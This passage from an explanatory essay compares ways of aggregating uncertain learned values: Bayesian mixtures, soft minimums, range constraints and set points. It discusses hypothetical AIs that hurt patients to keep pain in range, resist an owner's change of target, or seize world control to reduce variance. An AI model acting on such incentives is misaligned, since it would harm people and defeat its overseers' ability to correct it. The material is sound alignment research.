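- The AI maximises a Bayesian mix and not just the most probable function.
- The ideal function is among the candidates, and nothing unfairly lowers its probability.
- The AI has normalised the functions.
- If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the learning process includes them.

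The first condition makes no difference to the original robot, because its two functions never reward the same square, but it matters once there are compromise squares that both functions reward. Suppose the left function gives one extra square a reward of 0.7 and the right function gives it 0.5, and another extra square has these rewards reversed. A robot that follows only the more probable function still goes to the left square, where its expected reward is 0.50 per turn. A robot that follows the mix goes to the first compromise square, where its expected reward is 0.60.

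The compromise squares make the frontier of possible trade-offs bulge outwards, and Armstrong expects Goodhart effects to be milder with this rounded shape, even if some of the four conditions fail. The robot stays on a compromise square until one function's probability exceeds 62.5%, so a moderate error in the probabilities does little harm. With a flat frontier, a tiny error can move the robot from one end to the other. He also describes squares that score 1.5 under one function and −0.1 under the other. There the robot chooses the square that favours the left function and makes things worse according to the right function.

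Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to meet. Learning systems often favour simple explanations, and a function that captures everything people care about will not be simple. An AI could therefore give it a much lower probability than a cruder function that fits the data nearly as well. In that case, he accepts that forcing the AI to be "fair" between the candidate functions would be a reasonable second-best.

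### Good, necessary and disastrous variables

Armstrong later built a more detailed model to compare the mix with a minimum. It assumes that the AI has a complete list of the variables that might matter, but doesn't know which ones do. He sorts them into three classes:

- *Linear* variables are good in proportion to their amount, so the AI can trade them off freely.
- *Necessary* variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, make all the linear value worthless if they fall to zero or below.
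- *Disastrous* variables, such as freedom from suffering, do rapidly growing harm as they become more negative.

One variable can belong to two classes. For example, happiness might be linear in ordinary conditions but disastrous when very low. A requirement to keep a variable within a range becomes two variables, one for each limit.

Each candidate function picks out a certain number of variables from each class as the ones that really matter. Its score is

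U = (sum of its linear variables) × H − (sum of exp(−v) over its disastrous variables)

where H is 1 if all its necessary variables are above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose that n₁ of the N₁ linear candidates matter, n₂ of the N₂ necessary ones and n₃ of the N₃ disastrous ones, and that every selection is equally likely. Averaging over all the selections gives the Bayesian mix:

(n₁/N₁) × (sum of all linear candidates) × P − (n₃/N₃) × (sum of exp(−v) over all disastrous candidates)

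P is the probability that none of the failed variables was truly necessary. If only one has failed, P is 1 − n₂/N₂.

The minimum scores an outcome by whichever selection of variables gives it the lowest score. For example, suppose there are ten linear candidate variables, of which five matter, twenty necessary ones, of which two matter, and ten disastrous ones, of which one matters. At the start, every linear variable is 10, every necessary variable is positive, and the disastrous variables are high enough to ignore.

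| Change from the starting point | Bayesian mix | Minimum over candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Five linear variables fall to 0 and the other five rise to 30 | 75 | 0 |
| One necessary candidate fails | 45 | 0 |
| One disastrous candidate falls to −5 | 35 | −98 |

In the second row, using the minimum means assuming that the five variables that matter are exactly the five that fell. Armstrong objects that the linear class contains only variables that people are happy to trade off, so a designer who wanted to protect the low ones should have put them in another class. In the last row, the two rules differ only in the size of the penalty.

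The rules differ most over necessary variables. Armstrong imagines a trillion trillion candidates, only one of which is necessary. If any one of them fails, the minimum treats it as a total failure, while the mix reduces the linear value by one part in a trillion trillion. If the AI has good reason for its probabilities, the mix is clearly right here.

Mistakes about the numbers matter less than mistakes about the classes. If four of the twenty candidates are necessary instead of two, a single failure should cut the linear value by 20% instead of 10%. But if a designer lists a necessary variable as linear, the AI may let it fall to zero to gain a few points elsewhere, making the whole outcome worthless. A minimum over the candidates doesn't prevent this, because every candidate contains the same mistake.

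### What the minimum would give up for one repair

Armstrong's main argument against the minimum uses a case where one of the twenty necessary candidates has already failed and the linear variables are still worth 50. The minimum is 0, and it stays at 0 however much linear value the AI gives up, as long as some is left. Suppose a plan would cut the linear value from 50 to 0.001 but have a one-in-a-billion chance of repairing the failed variable. The plan raises the expected minimum from zero to a trillionth of a point, so the AI accepts it. It would accept even if the linear value had started at a million or a trillion.

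An AI maximising the mix would refuse, because the repair raises P from 0.9 to 1. Even if the repair were certain to work, the AI would give up at most 10% of the linear value for it.

Replacing the hard minimum in this example with a soft one only partly fixes the problem. The failed variable puts 10% of the candidates at 0 and leaves the rest at 50, so the averaged log-sum-exp with sharpness 1, weighting each candidate by its probability, gives a soft minimum of ln 10, or 2.30. Cutting the linear value to 0.001 would now lower the score to nearly zero, so the AI rejects the plan. But it would still cut the linear value from 50 to 10 for a one-in-18,000 chance of a repair, because doing so lowers the soft minimum by only 0.0004. If the linear value were a million points, the AI would give up all but 20 of them for a roughly one-in-a-billion chance. Once some candidates score near zero, the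 others' points beyond the first few add almost nothing to the soft minimum.

A minimum *inside* each candidate does not have this fault. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI has 1,000 units to invest, and investing x in a variable raises it to √x. The AI knows that people care about five of the variables and about 100 of another 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. The table gives the best levels when all the variables are equally easy to improve.

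| What the AI maximises | Each of the 5 known variables | Each of the 1,000 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 known variables | 14.1 | 0 |
| Expected average of the 105 that matter | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 that matter | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last row is a Bayesian mix of candidate functions, each a minimum. It protects every variable that might matter without sacrificing everything for an unlikely one. If one of the uncertain variables is a million times harder to improve, an AI that takes the minimum over all the candidates devotes 99.9% of its budget to that variable, and all the variables end up at 0.03. An AI that maximises the expected minimum devotes almost nothing to it and keeps the others near 1, accepting a 10% risk that the neglected variable matters.

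So an AI can use both a soft minimum and averaging. The soft minimum can describe how someone's values fit together, and the AI can then average over its uncertainty about which values those are.

### Can the mix absorb every argument for a minimum?

Armstrong concludes that if someone shows that a minimum avoids any problem, a designer can ask how bad the problem is and how much to give up to avoid it, then include the answers in the average. He admits that he has not fully proved this.

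In simple cases, averaging can protect against catastrophe if the candidates score it low enough. Suppose ten equally likely candidates all give a familiar plan 0.8. Nine of them give a strange plan 1, and the tenth gives it 0 because it destroys something important. The strange plan averages 0.9, so averaging favors it, while a minimum would favor the familiar one. Armstrong would say that if the loss is really a catastrophe, the tenth candidate should give it −10. The strange plan then averages −0.1 and is rejected. The designer gets the protection of a minimum and can also set how much average score to give up for it.

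One reader objected that probabilities are not enough if an opponent has chosen the unknown values. The reader imagined a driver crossing ground where an enemy has laid landmines. If the driver can't predict where the mines are but knows the enemy wants to hit the vehicle, it makes sense to plan for the worst arrangement, because the enemy will have looked for it.

Suppose a driver must choose between two roads, one of which takes 2 hours longer, and an enemy will mine one of them. Hitting the mine adds 10 hours. A driver who thinks each road is equally likely to be mined expects a delay of 5 hours on the short road and 7 on the long one, and so always takes the short road. An enemy who expects this mines the short road, and the driver is delayed 10 hours. If the driver tosses a coin to choose, the average delay is 6 hours whichever road is mined.

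The designer could try to correct the mix by giving the short road a 60% chance of being mined. Both roads then have an expected loss of 6 hours, so tossing the coin is one of the best choices. But always taking the short road scores equally well, and the enemy can exploit that. The correct probability depends on how the driver will choose, which no fixed set of weights captures. Armstrong's claim holds only if the mix includes a model of the opponent, which makes the problem one of game theory.

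It is less clear how much this matters for learned values. Most uncertainty about people's values comes from limited or ambiguous data, not from an opponent hiding them. There could still be opponents, such as a company that plants misleading examples in the training data to make an AI favour its products.

### Does averaging wrong functions make a right one?

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) claimed that no Goodhart problem remains if the AI properly accounts for all our uncertainty. Demski (2019) replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that averaging many functions that are not quite right produces another function that is not quite right. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he saw no reason it wouldn't eventually fail just as badly.

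Small errors in the averaged value function do little harm if they stay small for every possible outcome. If the average is always within half a point of the true function, the AI's choice is at most one point worse than the best available, because the average can undervalue the best outcome and overvalue the chosen one by at most half a point each. But an AI learns from familiar outcomes, and the data don't guarantee that its errors stay small in unfamiliar ones. Averaging helps there only if the candidate functions don't all err in the same direction.

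Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways in which optimising a measure can fail. Demski argues that the mix does not fully deal with even the mildest, the *regressional* kind, in which an AI that picks the highest of many noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose true values and errors both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option with an estimate of 4 is worth 2 on average, and a Bayesian AI lowers its estimate to match. But if the errors really have a standard deviation of 3, the option is worth only 0.4 on average, and the AI's corrected estimate is still 1.6 too high.

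Demski therefore thinks the AI needs *calibration*, which means learning to correct estimates that have been systematically too high or too low. If options with estimates above 0.99 have usually turned out to be worth 0.5, a calibrated AI marks them down and considers options estimated at 0.989 instead. Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee this unless one of the AI's hypotheses is true, an assumption known as *realizability*. Calibration can't help much with *extremal* Goodhart effects, where a measure fails at levels the AI has rarely or never seen.

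How bad the extremes are depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* that optimising a measure can damage the true goal when the gap between the two has a long-tailed distribution, in which enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Such errors are especially bad for an average. If nine of ten candidates give a bizarre outcome 0 and the tenth gives it 1,000, its average of 100 beats an outcome that all ten score at 50, whereas the minimum would reject it. Normalising the candidates, as Armstrong recommends, limits how far any one of them can pull the average, but only if the designer knows how high its scores can go.

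Demski also finds that if every function runs from 0 to 1, the true function needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any consideration. With a weight of 0.4, an outcome that scores 0 by the true function and 1 by all the others gets 0.6, while one with the reverse scores gets only 0.4. He adds that this is the worst case. Functions that fit the same human data should agree about much, which makes it harder to satisfy all the others while failing the true one completely.

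Armstrong answered in the comments that the one-half rule holds only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If that function falls steeply when some key variable is lost, the mix will usually avoid that loss. He added that if the best function is a smoothmin of some of the features an AI knows about, the best approximation looks like a smoothmin of all of them, with different weights.

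For one of the formulas, a soft minimum over everything people might value is exactly a Bayesian mix of candidate utility functions. If each candidate is a sum of −exp(−u) over the values that matter, the mix is the same sum over all the values, with each term multiplied by the probability that the value matters. When outcomes are certain, this mix ranks options the same way as a weighted log-sum-exp soft minimum. With sharpness 1 and values that are equally easy to improve, if a value has a 10% chance of mattering, the AI keeps it about 2.3 points below one that certainly matters.

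That answers Demski's worst case when the candidates have this shape, which is an assumption. Demski accepted that some extra assumptions were necessary and preferred to look for them in how an AI learns its hypotheses. He also noted that uncertainty alone doesn't make an AI pursue several goals at once. An AI that gives equal probability to wanting paperclips and wanting staples will make only one of them if objects that serve as both are inefficient to make. Armstrong's robot has the same problem, and the remedy is again some form of diminishing returns.

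Another commenter argued that a sensible AI would ask people before it carried out any plan that scored very badly under a plausible candidate for human values. Demski agreed that it would investigate, but said it wouldn't use up a galaxy's resources to settle ever finer details of human preferences. It would be left with some candidates that it couldn't tell apart without using too many resources, and it would then optimise their average as hard as it could. Shah's advice to keep learning therefore delays and shrinks the problem but doesn't remove it.

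As an alternative to the average, Demski mentioned a weighted product, which raises each candidate's score to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. As with a sum of logs, it would never be worth reducing one candidate's score to zero to raise the others. He expected this to have problems of its own. If an outcome scores zero on a candidate with a probability of one in a million, the whole product is zero, however well the outcome scores on all the others.

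For *adversarial* Goodhart effects, where something works against the measure, Demski thinks the AI probably needs to randomise, as the driver did. He is drawn to *quantilization*, in which an AI chooses at random from the best few per cent of a set of fairly ordinary actions rather than taking the highest-scoring one. The better the AI knows the true function, the smaller that percentage can safely be. He takes this as a sign that no amount of explicit uncertainty, short of perfect accuracy, makes unlimited optimisation safe.

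### What designers know but cannot write down

Armstrong's argument for the mix is about what a designer could in principle build with everything they know. He concedes that in practice people may be too clever when they try to list all their genuine preferences, and that a cruder rule based on a minimum might be safer. He would like the AI to correct for this bias itself, but doubts that anyone could program it to.

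Armstrong gives an example of such a correction. A robot heading for a flag loses one point for each turn it takes and 100 points if it runs over a baby. Its designers forgot to mention that they also value some of the other objects in its way, so they tell it that about one unfamiliar object in six is worth a tenth as much as a baby. The robot then loses an average of 1.7 points for each object it hits, and its best route crushes two. The designers had first said one in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, each time thinking they had allowed for their earlier mistakes. In hindsight, they value one in three. A robot that corrects for this pattern goes straight to one in three, which raises the average loss to 3.3 points per object, and crushes only one.

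This works because the designers were wrong about a single number, and the robot had seen them revise it several times. Armstrong acknowledges that there are kinds of uncertainty nobody has thought of yet. Before anyone thought of human values as complex and fragile, for example, nobody could have given an AI an estimate of how complex they are.

Wei Dai, a commenter on Armstrong's post, objected to this caution because an AI that stays uncertain forever will spend vast resources on things people might value but don't. Armstrong replied that he would accept that known loss to avoid a likely disaster, particularly since he thinks human values have diminishing returns to resources. If half the universe's resources can provide nearly all of what people want, people would lose little by wasting the other half. This reply is weaker for anyone who thinks twice as many happy lives are twice as good.

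The main practical advantage of a minimum over the mix is that it doesn't need probabilities, though the designer still has to choose a common scale and decide which candidates to include. One mistaken candidate that scores every good outcome badly can completely determine a minimum, whereas its probability limits its influence in the mix. A designer who is likely to include mistaken candidates should therefore prefer the mix, while one who is likely to underestimate important candidates has more reason to use a minimum.

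Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that requiring an AI to do well on a whole set of simplified measures can still miss features that nobody can measure. This problem applies to both soft minimums and averaging. Neth suggests that people let the AI optimise the best measure they have, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop it to build a better measure if they start to get worse. People don't have to write down their values to do this, but they do have to notice the harm in time, and the AI has to let them switch it off.

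## How does this compare with keeping each variable within its current range?

People could also protect values they failed to write down by having an AI keep the world roughly as it is. A *range constraint* requires a variable to stay between a floor and a ceiling, often set near its current level. An AI that runs someone's household might have to keep their sleep between 6 and 10 hours a night, the indoor temperature between 17 and 24 degrees, and their evenings with friends between one and four a week.

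The best argument for ranges starts from a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Armstrong quotes in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. Russell writes that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. A soft minimum protects a variable only if some learned value depends on it, while a range constraint can cover every variable the AI measures. The designer only has to know each variable's normal range, not whether the variable matters or whether higher values are better. Neither method helps with a variable that the AI doesn't measure.

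The other main difference is that keeping each variable within its current range also sets an upper limit. A log-sum-exp soft minimum or an increasing concave sum rises whenever any value rises, so it guards against low values but has no upper limit. A learned value may fall when a variable gets too high, as the score for being well rested does when someone sleeps fourteen hours. But the AI can only learn this if the data include people who slept that long.

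### Floors and ceilings for the twelve units

A range constraint determines which outcomes are allowed, so the AI still needs an objective to choose among them. In the 12-unit example, suppose health, friendship and learning each have a floor of 2 and the AI maximises their plain sum. It puts one unit into friendship and two into learning to reach the floors, then puts the other nine into health, which gives (27, 2, 2). If each value also has a ceiling of 10, the AI raises health and friendship to 10 and puts what is left into learning, which gives (10, 10, 3.7). The constraints prevent any value from being lost entirely, but most of the values end up at their floor or ceiling.

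To keep values away from their floors, the AI can maximise the logs of their distances above them:

ln(u₁ − 2) + ln(u₂ − 2) + ln(u₃ − 2)

As a value approaches 2, its logarithm falls without limit, so the AI never lets it reach 2. Mathematicians call such a term a *barrier*. This is the earlier sum of logs with each zero point moved to the floor, so the original was already a barrier with floors at zero. Here the AI uses 3.7 units to reach the three floors and divides the other 8.3 equally, for an outcome of (10.3, 7.6, 4.8).

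A designer can also add the barrier to another objective and choose its weight. If the AI maximises the plain sum plus the barrier, the outcome is (23.0, 3.7, 2.5). If the barrier has a tenth of that weight, the outcome is (26.6, 2.2, 2.0), which is close to the outcome under strict floors.

Ceilings work the same way. Adding ln(10 − u) for each value makes that value's two logarithms peak together at 6, halfway between the edges. The AI could instead maximise the smallest of all six distances:

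min(u₁ − 2, 10 − u₁, u₂ − 2, 10 − u₂, u₃ − 2, 10 − u₃)

This can never exceed 4, which it reaches at (6, 6, 6). That outcome takes two units of effort for health, three for friendship and six for learning, so the AI spends 11 of its 12 units. The table shows results for smaller and larger budgets.

| What the AI maximises | 8 units | 12 units | 24 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logs | (8, 5.3, 2.7) | (12, 8, 4) | (24, 16, 8) |
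| Hard minimum | (4.4, 4.4, 4.4) | (6.5, 6.5, 6.5) | (13.1, 13.1, 13.1) |
| Logs of distances above the floors | (6.3, 4.9, 3.4) | (10.3, 7.6, 4.8) | (22.3, 15.6, 8.8) |
| Logs of distances to both edges | (5.1, 4.7, 3.9) | (6, 6, 6) | (6, 6, 6) |
| Smallest distance to any edge | (4.4, 4.4, 4.4) | (6, 6, 6) | (6, 6, 6) |

When effort is scarce, the rules with ceilings behave much like the ones without them. They differ when the AI has more resources than it needs. An AI with ceilings stops at (6, 6, 6) whether it has 24 units or 24 million. That is reassuring if higher levels are dangerous or unfamiliar, but wasteful if the person would have enjoyed more friendship.

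The midpoint has no special merit either. The designer may have meant only that anything from 2 to 10 is acceptable, yet both formulas score 6 as better than 9.

A variable's distance to the edge of its range also depends on the scale used to measure it. Dividing each distance by the width of the range solves this, much as range normalisation does for learned values, but it gives enormous influence to variables that have hardly ever changed. If a clock has always hung at the same height, its range is almost zero, so moving it by a centimetre counts as a huge violation.

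Armstrong shows that his model of linear, necessary and disastrous variables can include ranges too. To keep v between 2 and 10, the designer adds v − 2 and 10 − v to the necessary variables. If L is the total of the linear variables and H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

L × H(v − 2) × H(10 − v)

H has no effect on the AI's utility inside the range but reduces it to zero at the edges. Armstrong mentions that a function with a more gradual step could replace H. If the AI gives each limit only a 10% chance of being necessary, it expects to lose 10% of L by leaving the range, so it will leave whenever doing so raises L by more than a ninth.

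The designer could instead list v − 2 and 10 − v as disastrous variables, which subtracts

exp(−(v − 2)) + exp(−(10 − v))

from the score. This penalty is about 0.04 in the middle of the range, 1 at either edge and 20 at three points beyond an edge. It is also the sum that an AI would minimise if it maximised a log-sum-exp soft minimum of the two distances with a sharpness of 1. A soft minimum can therefore enforce a ceiling, provided someone gives it the distance below that ceiling as one of its inputs.

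### Where would the limits come from?

Armstrong outlines a way to learn limits in *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, a research plan. He starts from two test environments by Victoria Krakovna, who studies how to stop AI systems causing side effects. In one, a sushi roll moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and the agent shouldn't knock it off on the way to its goal. In the other, a vase is about to fall off a belt and smash. The agent should take the vase off the belt, and shouldn't put it back afterwards to return things to how they would have been.

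Knocking off the sushi and rescuing the vase both change what would have happened, so a rule against moving too far from some baseline cannot distinguish them. Armstrong calls such rules "syntactic" and wants something more "semantic", based on what the objects mean to people. He suggests an agent could learn much of this from what typically happens. People usually eat the sushi they order, and they rarely put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts.

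In his plan, the agent would observe many copies of such environments, some with simulated humans and some with other artificial agents, where life was already going acceptably. The agent would then get a job, such as cleaning or transporting things, and have to do it while keeping the world's features, and the correlations between them, close to normal. The programmers would supply the features, so the agent wouldn't have to discover which variables to watch.

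The correlations matter because a combination can be abnormal even when each variable is within its range. A heart rate of 150 is normal for someone running and an emergency for someone asleep, but separate ranges for heart rate and activity would allow both combinations.

Having many variables also makes it hard to choose how wide to make the ranges. Suppose someone's sleep follows a bell curve with an average of 7.5 hours and a standard deviation of 0.8. A range from 5.9 to 9.1 hours includes 95% of nights. If an AI uses 95% ranges for 1,000 independent variables, about 50 of them will be outside their range on an ordinary day, and the chance that all are inside is about one in 2 × 10²². For all 1,000 to be inside on 95% of ordinary days, each range would have to be about twice as wide. The range for sleep would then run from 4.3 to 10.7 hours, which would allow the AI to keep someone at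 4.5 hours every night.

An AI could avoid fixed edges by scoring each outcome by the logarithm of its probability in the world as it was. For independent variables that follow bell curves, this is a constant minus

(v₁ − m₁)²/(2s₁²) + (v₂ − m₂)²/(2s₂²) + … + (vₙ − mₙ)²/(2sₙ²)

where m is a variable's average and s is its standard deviation. Small departures then cost little and large ones cost a lot, and variables that normally fluctuate have more freedom.

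### The surgeon who keeps patients in pain

Keeping each variable within its current range can preserve bad conditions as well as good ones. Armstrong expects the first version of his agent to be far too conservative, and mentions an AI surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep their pain after operations at a similar level. Suppose patients have always reported pain between 3 and 6 on a ten-point scale the day after a certain operation. If the AI operates so well that its patients would report 1, it has a reason to hurt them to bring their pain back into that range. Similarly, an AI that kept every public-health statistic within its current range would stop the number of malaria deaths from falling below its current range.

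The designer could remove the floor on pain, but this means telling the AI that pain is bad, and ranges were attractive because they didn't need such information. If a soft minimum includes "freedom from pain" as a learned value, a drop in pain always raises the score. This seems a decisive advantage wherever people know which direction is better.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tried to learn the direction from the present state of the world. In their main example, a robot enters a room where Alice has been living and finds a vase still intact in the middle of it. If Alice didn't care about vases, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot infers that she does.

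Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, looks for the reward function that would have made Alice most likely to leave the room in its present state if she had been pursuing it. It assumes that she acts almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always picks the best one when the differences are large. The robot adds the inferred reward to the reward for its own task in a weighted sum. One of the researchers, commenting on Armstrong's project, conceded that this way of combining them isn't very principled.

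Shah and colleagues compared their robot with one that was penalised for any difference from the room's initial features, which amounts to giving every variable a range of zero width. In one test, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The penalised robot broke the train immediately, because this kept the train's position from changing. Their own robot inferred that Alice wanted the train unbroken and didn't care where it was, so it went around it. A range based on a few minutes of observation would also have avoided this failure, because it would have covered the whole track.

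Ranges do worse in two of their other tests. In the first, a basket that used to be empty holds two apples, and the robot has no task of its own. Their robot inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more, while the penalised robot did nothing. A range based on the past would run from zero to two apples and forbid a third. In the second, the toy train will stop unless the robot uses the last battery. The penalised robot counted use of the battery as damage and let the train stop, unless keeping it running was explicitly part of its task and the penalty was small. Their robot delivered the battery.

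The penalised robot did better in one test, where a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Shah and colleagues' robot could infer nothing about her wishes from the intact vase, so it broke the vase on its way to a different goal, while the penalised robot avoided it. Shah and colleagues' robot did this only when it knew where Alice had started, because otherwise it would also consider routes on which she might have broken the vase.

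These were small demonstrations in which the robot had an accurate model of its world and the programmers had listed the relevant features. Although the method can identify changes that people want, the inferred reward tends to rank the present state highest, because the algorithm assumes that Alice was aiming for something like it. Shah and colleagues note that a robot following this reward alone would therefore probably do nothing.

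Another response to the freezing problem is to have the AI ask for permission before it moves a variable outside its range. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a conservative plan as one that resembles the training examples. If an AI has seen agents move boxes only along the ground, a conservative plan keeps them on the ground even though the AI could fly. A plan to turn all available matter into pink cars would include steps unlike anything in the examples, such as taking stars apart, so the AI would not carry them out automatically. If an unfamiliar plan looks better in other important ways, the AI flags the unfamiliar steps.

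A surgeon AI could use this to report that its patients will have unusually little pain and ask whether that is acceptable. A person could easily answer that question, but would find it much harder to approve a plan that moves thousands of variables slightly outside their ranges.

### Thresholds and set points

A *threshold* sets a floor but no ceiling. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, including Vamplew, have studied agents that rank their values by priority and count each one only up to its threshold. The agent compares two options on the first value and considers the next value only if the options tie. The driver with a toll budget in the earlier example used this method. Once a value has reached its threshold, further increases count neither for nor against an option.

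In the 12-unit example, suppose learning has first priority up to a threshold of 2, friendship comes next with the same threshold, and health gets whatever is left. The outcome is (27, 2, 2), as it was for the plain sum with floors. If learning becomes ten times harder, all 12 units raise it only to 1.2, which is still below its threshold, so the agent puts everything into learning and the outcome is (0, 0, 1.2). In the same situation, the soft minimum with β = 1 leads to (4.3, 3.9, 0.9), which most people would surely prefer.

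Roland Pihlakas, who worked with Smith on functions that penalise losses more heavily than they reward gains, proposes penalising excess as well. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he takes his model from *homeostasis*, the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature and hunger within healthy limits. Each objective has a *set point*, or target level. With t for a set point and w for a weight, his simplest objective is

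−w₁(u₁ − t₁)² − w₂(u₂ − t₂)² − … − wₙ(uₙ − tₙ)²

This has the same form as the log-probability score above, where each variable's set point was its average and its weight was 1/(2s²). Pihlakas's set points can differ from the average, so his surgeon could aim for no pain.

He claims that such an agent will balance its objectives, since twice the usual food doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. With equal weights and set points of 6 in the 12-unit example, it does aim for (6, 6, 6), and with only 8 units of effort it chooses (5.3, 4.9, 3.8). But many small improvements can outweigh one large loss, as they can under a soft minimum. If one value falls from 6 to 0, the penalty is 36. Correcting a value that is two points off target removes a penalty of 4, so the agent would accept the loss to correct ten such values, which removes 40.

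Pihlakas also claims that the agent will rest once its targets are met. An AI that has to make 100 paperclips would make about that many and stop, instead of continuing to look for improvements. But the agent can only rest if every target is reachable. Suppose a unit of effort raises learning by only 0.001 points. The agent will spend about five units bringing health and friendship close to 6 and the rest on learning, whether it has 12 units or 6,000. Pihlakas acknowledges that an impossible objective could take up all of the agent's attention, and writes that some kind of triage would then be necessary.

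His third claim is that people could easily correct or interrupt such an agent. He argues it would expect its set points to change, so it would have little reason to plan far ahead or prevent the change. Whether this holds depends on which set points the agent uses to judge the future. Suppose it meets its target of 15 widgets a day, and its owner wants to raise the target to 30. If it judges the future by the old set point, it would lose 225 points by making 30 widgets, so it has a reason to resist. If it judges each day by that day's set point, it has a reason to persuade its owner to choose easy targets. Pihlakas says the agent should neither resist changes nor cause them, but that the details still need to be worked out and tested.

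He doesn't think every objective should have a set point. For those with no natural upper limit, such as accumulating money, he recommends concave functions with diminishing returns. He also accepts that some safety rules might need absolute priority, as in thresholded methods, but warns that this could cause extreme losses in the objectives ranked below them.

### Making exactly fifteen widgets

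Armstrong makes his main objection to targets of this kind in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. He imagines an AI that builds widgets and can choose among five policies. Conventional methods produce 10 widgets, efficient ones 15, and new inventions 30. Dominating the world's widget industry produces 10,000, and taking over the world and optimising the universe for widgets produces 10⁶⁰.

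An AI that wants as many widgets as possible will prefer the last policy, and an AI with a target of 10,000 widgets also benefits from a lot of control over the world. But an AI with a target of 15, or a range from 20 to 30, seems to have no reason to do anything drastic.

Armstrong argues that this changes once random events affect production. Suppose the AI maximises −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets it makes. Expanding the square gives an expected score of

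−E(v²) + 30E(v) − 225

E(v) is the average of v. The variance of v is E(v²) − E(v)², so we can replace E(v²) with var(v) + E(v)². Rearranging gives

−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²

The second term is zero if the AI makes 15 widgets on average, which ordinary efficient methods achieve. But the first term keeps rewarding the AI for making production steadier. A factory that averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2 scores −4. One that averages 15.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores −0.26, so the AI would choose the steadier factory even though its average slightly misses the target.

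The AI could keep the number of widgets normal but make its variance abnormally low by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers and removing anyone who might interfere. Armstrong thinks this could lead the AI to take over the world, because few countries would let it gain that much power and it would have to overcome their resistance.

The AI in the 12-unit example therefore stopped after 11 units only because nothing in that example happens by chance. If health, friendship and learning fluctuated, the AI would have a use for the twelfth unit and for any further units that made the three values steadier.

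The log-probability score has the same problem. With 1,000 independent variables that follow bell curves, an ordinary day scores about 500 points below the maximum, give or take 22. The maximum occurs when every variable is exactly at its average, which has never happened. An AI that used this score to make the world as typical as possible would therefore make it more uniform than it has ever been.

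Armstrong's formula is correct, but the incentive it creates has a limit. A factory that scores −4 can gain at most 4 points from any amount of control, whereas an AI that maximises widgets can gain 10⁶⁰. If a takeover reduced the AI's score on other values by more than 4 points, the AI wouldn't attempt it. This limit helps only if the AI's objective includes the things a takeover would damage. One commenter on Armstrong's post asked why the objective wouldn't include every variable people care about, and another replied that nobody yet knows how to express them all in mathematics or code. The possible gain also increases with the number of set points, so with 1,000 of them, each with the same variance as the widgets, the AI could gain 4,000 points.

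A designer can weaken the incentive by giving every level within a wide range the same score. Suppose the AI loses a point only on days when it makes fewer than 10 widgets or more than 20. If daily output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, this happens on about 1.2% of days. Halving the standard deviation reduces that to less than one day in a million, after which the AI has almost nothing left to gain.

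The designer could also penalise only the error in the average, (E(v) − 15)², which removes the variance from the formula. Making no widgets on half the days and 30 on the others would then score the same as making 15 every day.

Soft minimums and diminishing returns can also reward steadiness. Armstrong notes that any function with a peak at 15 must curve downwards around it, and that this curvature penalises variation. Concave functions curve downwards too, even without a peak. To compare the rules, suppose one value is equally likely to be 6 or 10, for an average of 8, and a second value is always 8. The table shows how far below 8 an AI would let the first value settle to remove the variation, if it scores each outcome and then averages the scores.

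| Rule | Points the AI would give up for steadiness |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 |
| Sum of logs | 0.25 |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | 0.74 |
| Hard minimum | 1 |
| Squared penalty, set point 8 | 2 |

The objection is strongest against set points, but it also applies to soft minimums. The sum of logs is much less affected, and the effect shrinks as the value rises. If the first value varied between 78 and 82 instead, an AI maximising the sum of logs would give up only 0.025 points. An AI that takes the soft minimum of each value's expected level has no reason to reduce variation, but it also does not protect people from it.

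Another reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that almost any goal gives an AI some reason to reduce uncertainty, because a rival with different goals might take over the world first. Even the weighted sum does, since the possibility of a hostile takeover lowers the average score. But while an AI with a set point may have nothing left to gain except keeping its variables steady, an AI maximising a soft minimum can always gain by raising its values further. It therefore has a reason to acquire more resources even when it faces no uncertainty.

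## Which extreme outcomes can still come out on top?

An AI that maximises a sharp soft minimum or a sum of logs tends not to sacrifice one learned value to raise another, but it can still choose an *extreme optimum*, a highest-scoring outcome in which some variable lies far outside the levels people have experienced. This can happen in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. The aggregate may leave out something people care about. The AI may have enough resources to push every value far beyond ordinary levels. One value may be so hard to raise that the AI spends most of its effort on it. The learned values may also all score the same strange outcome too highly.

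### A missing value falls to its minimum

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) warns that an AI will often set variables omitted from its objective to extreme values. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replace Russell's "often" with a theorem. Their model makes these assumptions:

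- People care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- The attributes share a limited capacity. Raising any one of them uses some of it, and lowering any one frees some.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The AI's objective, the *proxy*, depends on fewer than L attributes. It is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute it includes.
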